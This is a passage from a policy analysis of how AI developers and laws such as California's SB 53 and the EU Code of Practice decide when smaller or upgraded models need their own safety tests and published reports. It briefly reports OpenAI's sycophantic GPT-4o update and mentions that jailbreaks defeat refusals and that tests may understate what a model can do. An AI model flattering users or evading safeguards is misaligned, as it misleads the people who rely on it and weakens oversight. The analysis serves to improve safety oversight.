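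| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and 90B, September | Models with added image understanding | Cited the Llama 3.1 tests and ran targeted tests of the new ability | Relied on the Llama 3.1 tests |
| Llama 3.3 70B, December | Upgrade of the 70B model | Cited tests of "the Llama 3 family" | Cited tests of the same family |

In *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, the card for the two smallest models, Meta named the reference models and explicitly argued that their results applied because the new ones were "smaller and less capable". This was plausible, since on the MATH benchmark the model with 3 billion parameters (3B) scored 48.0% and the one with 1 billion (1B) scored 30.6%, against 73.8% for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta also disclosed that it had used distillation from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B.

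The Vision models could understand images, which the models Meta had already tested could not, so the earlier results could not cover everything. *Llama 3.2 11B Vision* reports that Meta ran extra tests and found that image understanding was unlikely to have increased the models' scientific capabilities. Meta judged that vision had little bearing on hacking and ran no new cyber tests. This approach is sensible because Meta tested what had changed and relied on earlier results for the rest. The two Vision models also matched Llama 3.1 8B and 70B exactly on several published text benchmarks, which supports the approach. However, Meta did not publish scores for the extra tests.

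Llama 3.3 needed the argument most, and Meta did not make it. Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* describes tests of the Llama 3 family without saying whether they included Llama 3.3. The description of the cyber study is almost the same as in the Llama 3.2 cards, where Meta said it had tested Llama 3.1 405B, so these were probably the old tests. Meta could not simply have called the new model less capable this time:

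| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48.0 | 50.5 | 49.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 80.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 66.4 | 68.9 | 73.3 |

Llama 3.3 was ahead of the 405B model on three of the nine benchmarks in the card and slightly behind on most of the others. The differences are small, and Meta could reasonably have argued that the two models were about equally capable and that 405B was well below any dangerous level, but it would have needed to show how far below. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a critique of companies' safety reporting, objects that Meta gave only a vague statement on 405B's chemical and biological risk, saying it had "not detected a meaningful uplift"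 in what malicious users could do. Readers can't tell from that statement how much more capable a later model could safely be. Users have since posted more than 600 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 on Hugging Face, the site where Meta shares it, and any of them could differ from the model Meta released.

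## How can a rule decide which releases need their own report?

In 2024 developers largely decided for themselves whether a small model or an upgrade needed new tests and a published result. Companies and legislators have since written rules that limit this choice, some more than others. They follow five main designs:

- A quick screen. From October 2024, Anthropic used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a new model needed a full one.
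- A list of covered deployments. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its safety framework, describes the kinds of release it applies to.
- Periodic reports. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026, Anthropic reports every few months on all the models it offers to the public.
- A legal duty for new and "substantially modified" models. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, works this way.
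- Lighter duties for a model that is as safe as a reference model. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU AI Act, allows for this.

GPT-4o mini and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet are useful test cases because the first is clearly a smaller version of an existing model and the second is clearly an upgrade. Of these rules, only Anthropic's screen applied to either release, and it covered only Sonnet. The table therefore shows what each rule would have required if it had applied to both.

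| Design | GPT-4o mini | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Quick screen | No full assessment, nothing to publish | Depends on which earlier model counts as the last one fully assessed |
| List of covered deployments | Probably not covered | Covered; results published if it counts as a "major" deployment |
| Periodic reports | Included in the next report, perhaps together with GPT-4o | Its own analysis at release if "significantly more capable", otherwise included in the next report |
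| New or substantially modified models | Its own report at launch | Its own report at launch if the developer considers the change substantial |
| As safe as a reference model | A short comparison with GPT-4o | The full duties, because it was more capable than the original |

### A quick screen before a full assessment

Anthropic's 2024 screen checked whether a model had met either the 4x compute trigger or the six-month trigger. Anthropic appears to have kept this design through two revisions in 2025 and replaced it in a February 2026 rewrite.

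A screen takes few resources and lets experts spend their time on models that have changed. OpenAI could have screened GPT-4o mini alongside GPT-4o, found that the smaller model was less capable, and done no further testing.

The main weakness is that Anthropic did not have to publish the result. A reader who sees no new assessment can't tell whether the model was far below the trigger or just under it. The company could largely fix this by naming the earlier model it used for comparison, giving the date of that model's last full assessment, and publishing the new model's result beside the level that would have triggered a full assessment.

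A screen can also miss a gain if it combines several skills into one score. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 17.8 points behind the original Sonnet on graduate-level science and 7.2 points ahead on software repair. The average difference is −5.3 points, so Haiku would look weaker on a combined score, which would hide its gain in software repair. Screening each risk domain separately avoids this.

OpenAI's 2025 framework uses a different kind of screen. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, and each test has a score, fixed in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and can ask for "deep dives" such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI relied on automated tests because it was releasing models more often, thanks partly to reasoning methods that could add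 capabilities with less training than before.

Because OpenAI compares each model with a fixed score instead of an earlier model, nobody has to decide which earlier model to use as the baseline. This would have avoided the uncertainty over the upgraded Sonnet. A series of small upgrades also can't pass the screen merely because each is close to the one before, provided OpenAI tests them.

A fixed score needs a safety margin, however. OpenAI accepts that one round of elicitation gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, argues that these tests are meant to establish an upper bound, which OpenAI could estimate by adding a buffer for better elicitation. OpenAI says it takes the uncertainty into account but does not specify a buffer. Without one, a model that scores just below the cutoff could pass even though a better prompt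 would raise its score above it.

### A list of covered deployments

OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless OpenAI has already documented safeguards for the risks involved. It gives four examples:

- every frontier model OpenAI plans to release
- any agent that substantially advances the frontier of capability, including significant agents used only inside the company
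- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or adding major features, if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply
- incremental updates or distilled models with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

The last example comes closest to the 2024 releases and is the hardest to apply. OpenAI can learn that a gain was unexpectedly large only by measuring it, so the rule works only if the company also tests updates it expects to be minor, which the framework does not require. OpenAI misjudged the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which it began rolling out nine days after the date on the framework. A similar misjudgement could keep an update with new dangerous capabilities off the list.

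In a footnote, OpenAI adds that a model it distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the high threshold will usually need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. This is a sensible default for a smaller version of an existing model, but it again depends on what staff expect before they test.

GPT-4o mini would probably not have been covered. OpenAI said in April 2025 that even GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, and GPT-4o mini was weaker than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated below high in every category. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4o mini under the new framework, it would not have tested for persuasion, GPT-4o's highest-risk category, because it removed that category in 2025.

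This rule would have covered the upgraded Sonnet on at least one ground, because computer use was a significant new feature and it was reasonable to ask whether earlier tests still applied to a model that could operate a computer. Anthropic could also hardly have denied that its best coding model was a frontier model. The rule would have applied regardless of how much the model's effective compute had grown or how many months had passed since the last assessment.

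OpenAI's promise to publish is narrower than its list of covered deployments. For "major deployments", it promises to release the scope of testing, the capability evaluations in each category and the reasons for its decision. It does not define "major" or say that every covered deployment is major, so it could test an update and publish nothing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the wide scope of testing but considers the information OpenAI publishes about evaluations and elicitation inadequate. It also notes that outsiders test a model only if OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants it, whereas OpenAI had promised independent audits in its 2023 framework.

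Google has a similar rule. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers twelve companies' policies, including version 3.0 of Google's Frontier Safety Framework. The rule Google described in November 2025 calls for an assessment after a material increase in performance, whether or not Google expected the increase, which improves on OpenAI's wording.

A list takes little work to apply, since the developer can skip releases that plainly pose no new risk. It fails when a release fits none of the descriptions, or when the company interprets a word such as "frontier" narrowly. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision in unclear cases.

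### Periodic reports on every deployed model

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication, and some models used only inside the company. Anthropic has to include capability tests, results and safeguards for each model, and explain how much risk remains. It can assess similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

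Under this rule, a developer can't leave a model out by calling its release minor. The rule also makes the developer revisit older models, whose test results may be out of date. OpenAI would have had to include GPT-4o mini in a report, though perhaps only with a short explanation of why GPT-4o's results also covered it, which is largely what was missing in 2024.

Anthropic organised its first report, *Risk Report* (2026), by threat. The first threat is sabotage by an AI system, and that chapter identifies the relevant models. This structure avoids repeating the same argument for each model, but a reader interested in one small model may have to look for it in several chapters.

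The main disadvantage is delay. If a developer releases a model the day after a coverage date, the next report may come out 30 days later without covering it. The report after that may take another six months, so the public could wait about seven months.

Suppose OpenAI had followed this rule in 2024 and published a report on 8 August, the day it released the GPT-4o system card. The report's coverage date could have been as early as 9 July, nine days before the launch of GPT-4o mini. OpenAI could then have left the small model out until the next report in February 2025. A model that a company releases and withdraws between two coverage dates might not appear in any report.

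To reduce this delay, Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. This baseline is better than the one in its 2024 policy, because readers can look up the earlier analyses. But the policy gives no number for "significantly", and a conclusion without scores in a system card might count as an analysis. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet had such a conclusion, so under this rule Anthropic could have compared the October upgrade with that model instead of Claude 3 Opus and found a smaller gain.

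The rule for separate analyses refers to chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not to cyberattacks. Anthropic addresses that risk in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it wrote to comply with SB 53 and other regulations.

Periodic reports take a lot of work, but the amount depends less on how many models a company releases than it would if each release needed its own report. Anthropic intends them to be more thorough than system cards. In July 2026 it began allowing the 30-day gap so that authors would not have to add very recent developments at the last minute.

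Anthropic must commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests a review. A report on models like those of 2024 would normally need no outside review. Anthropic can also change these rules. It revised the policy four times between the February 2026 rewrite and 8 July, and one of those revisions changed the rule on separate analyses.

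### Legal duties for new and "substantially modified" models

A company can't rewrite a law in the same way. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card with this information meets the requirement.

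The deadline is the clearest improvement over 2024. OpenAI and Google were late in publishing the cards relevant to GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the law would prohibit such a delay for any model it covered.

The law does not treat a model as deployed if the developer gives it to others mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A developer might therefore repeat Google's argument about experimental releases, though it would be hard to sustain for a model that anyone could select in a consumer app.

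#### Which models are large enough?

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes operations the developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. If a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and uses another 2 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total reaches 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the improved model is a frontier model, even though the original was not.

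The way the law counts compute favors small models. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a small model on the outputs of a larger model that took 3 × 10²⁶. The definition does not mention compute spent on the larger model, so the small one would probably stay far below the threshold, no matter how much it learned from those outputs.

This limit was deliberate. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" aimed at developers of the most powerful and expensive models. The legislature acknowledged in the law that models behind the frontier might later pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

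OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published the training compute of the two 2024 models, so outsiders can't be sure whether either would have exceeded the threshold. GPT-4o mini probably would not have, since its price suggests it is a small model. If we ignore the threshold, GPT-4o mini would have needed its own report because it was a new model, regardless of how it compared with GPT-4o.

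That report might still have contained little, because the law requires summaries of the assessments that a developer carries out under its own framework. If the framework allows the developer to skip tests on small models, there may be few results to summarise.

#### What is a substantial modification?

Under SB 53, the upgraded Sonnet would have needed a report if Anthropic had considered it "substantially modified." The law does not define that term, but requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides. Two companies could make similar upgrades and disagree about whether a report is needed. METR lists twelve companies' policies, which gives an idea of how many definitions there might be.

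OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company complies with the Californian law, but it does not use the phrase "substantially modified". The closest passage gives further post-training that materially changes a model's capabilities as a reason to update its safety report, but OpenAI limits that passage to models subject to the EU AI Act. This is a weak answer to a question posed specifically in the law. Anthropic's definition would belong in its Frontier Compliance Framework, since the company treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document.

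SB 53 also does not specify which earlier version a developer should use for comparison, so a series of modest upgrades may never count as a substantial modification.

Even if Anthropic had reported on the upgraded Sonnet, the law might not have made it publish the missing scores. The law requires a summary of results and does not mention thresholds or elicitation, so Anthropic's October 2024 addendum may already have come close to meeting it. Developers may also leave out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they left out and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

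The law may do more to discourage misleading claims. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Under such a rule, Anthropic might have explained more carefully how both its October models could have undergone "comprehensive testing" without triggering the full evaluation protocol.

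#### Enforcement in California and the New York law

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow the developer's own framework. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties, so a critic who thinks a company wrongly called an upgrade minor can't sue under this part of the law.

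The law adds little work for developers, because most of them already write system cards. It is most likely to fail because of its compute threshold and because it doesn't define a "substantial" modification. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, considering how easily outsiders can verify whether the law covers a particular model. The department does not have to review what counts as a substantial modification.

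New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. While the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, MultiState (2025), which follows state legislation, described it as similar to the final version of SB 53. That comparison is only a rough guide to how the Act treats small models and upgrades, because the governor can ask for amendments before signing.

### Lighter duties for a model as safe as a reference model

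The EU design uses the reference-model argument directly. A developer has less to do if it can show that a new model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed properly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites the Code of Practice's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models (Appendix 2.2) but does not set out the conditions.

OpenAI explains only how it uses the rule when deciding whether to update an existing safety report. It considers the question every six months for its most capable frontier models, and does not think an update is necessary in any of three cases:

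- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

The exception for an upcoming release saves work on a report that will soon be out of date, but users may keep using the old model after the new one arrives. If OpenAI postpones the new model, the old report also stays out of date for longer.

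This design best suits releases like GPT-4o mini. OpenAI had already assessed GPT-4o, a stronger model from the same generation, and could have compared the two on a few inexpensive tests in each risk domain. A public version of the rule would also have required OpenAI to publish the GPT-4o results by the day GPT-4o mini came out.

The upgraded Sonnet should not have qualified, because Anthropic had found it more capable than the original in all three risk domains. The rule therefore separates the two cases more clearly than the other designs do, requiring little when a new model is weaker and full tests when it is stronger.

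The word "safe" can be ambiguous, however, because it covers safeguards as well as capabilities. A developer might argue that an upgrade is as safe as its predecessor because it refuses more dangerous requests, even though it is more capable of helping with them. Since jailbreaks can defeat refusals, a cautious rule would require the developer to compare the models' capabilities without safeguards first, and count any improvement in safeguards separately.

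As with the other designs, each release should be compared with a model that has had a full assessment, so that small increases in risk can't add up unnoticed.

OpenAI may also run "lighter-touch" evaluations when it releases an updated model or suspects that a model's risks have changed. These could provide the evidence for a comparison, but the framework does not require them. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, but does not say whether it will publish later updates to a report.

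METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code, separates a model's first report from later changes, with one part on what a report contains and another on how to update it. A developer that follows this structure can publish a short amendment for an upgrade instead of repeating the whole report.

### Combining the rules and measuring the change

In its June 2026 proposals for AI legislation, Anthropic (2026) combined release-based and periodic reporting. A developer would publish a system card whenever it released a covered model or added a major new capability, and a risk report at least every six months. The card would give users timely information about new models, and the periodic report would cover changes that had seemed too small for a card.

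Under this proposal, computer use alone would have required a card for the upgraded Sonnet. It is less clear whether an upgrade that only improved a model's existing abilities would need one, because it might count as neither a new release nor a new capability. Readers might then wait six months for the results. When Anthropic explained its compliance with SB 53, it had proposed that developers also update their cards after a substantial modification, which would cover such an upgrade more clearly.

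Under all of these rules, someone must still decide what counts as a "significant", "material" or "substantial" change. A more exact rule could require the developer to compare each new model with a fully assessed one in every risk domain, and to run further tests if the new model scores higher by more than chance is likely to explain.

The rule could require further tests when a gain exceeds two standard errors. The upgraded Sonnet gained about 1.3 points on the American institute's hacking challenges, with a standard error of about 1.5, so it would have fallen short of the threshold of about 3 points. The developer would still have had to publish the comparison, so readers could have seen how small the change was.

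Such a rule would produce some false alarms. If a developer runs five independent tests, each with a 5% chance of falsely indicating a gain, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. That rate is acceptable if an alarm only leads to another test, but it would be too high if an alarm automatically stopped a release.

Missing a real gain is the more serious mistake. A test with few tasks can miss one because its standard error is large, so a developer could avoid further work by using a small or imprecise test. The rule would therefore have to set a minimum standard for the tests and require further testing of any model close to a capability threshold, even if its measured gain was small.
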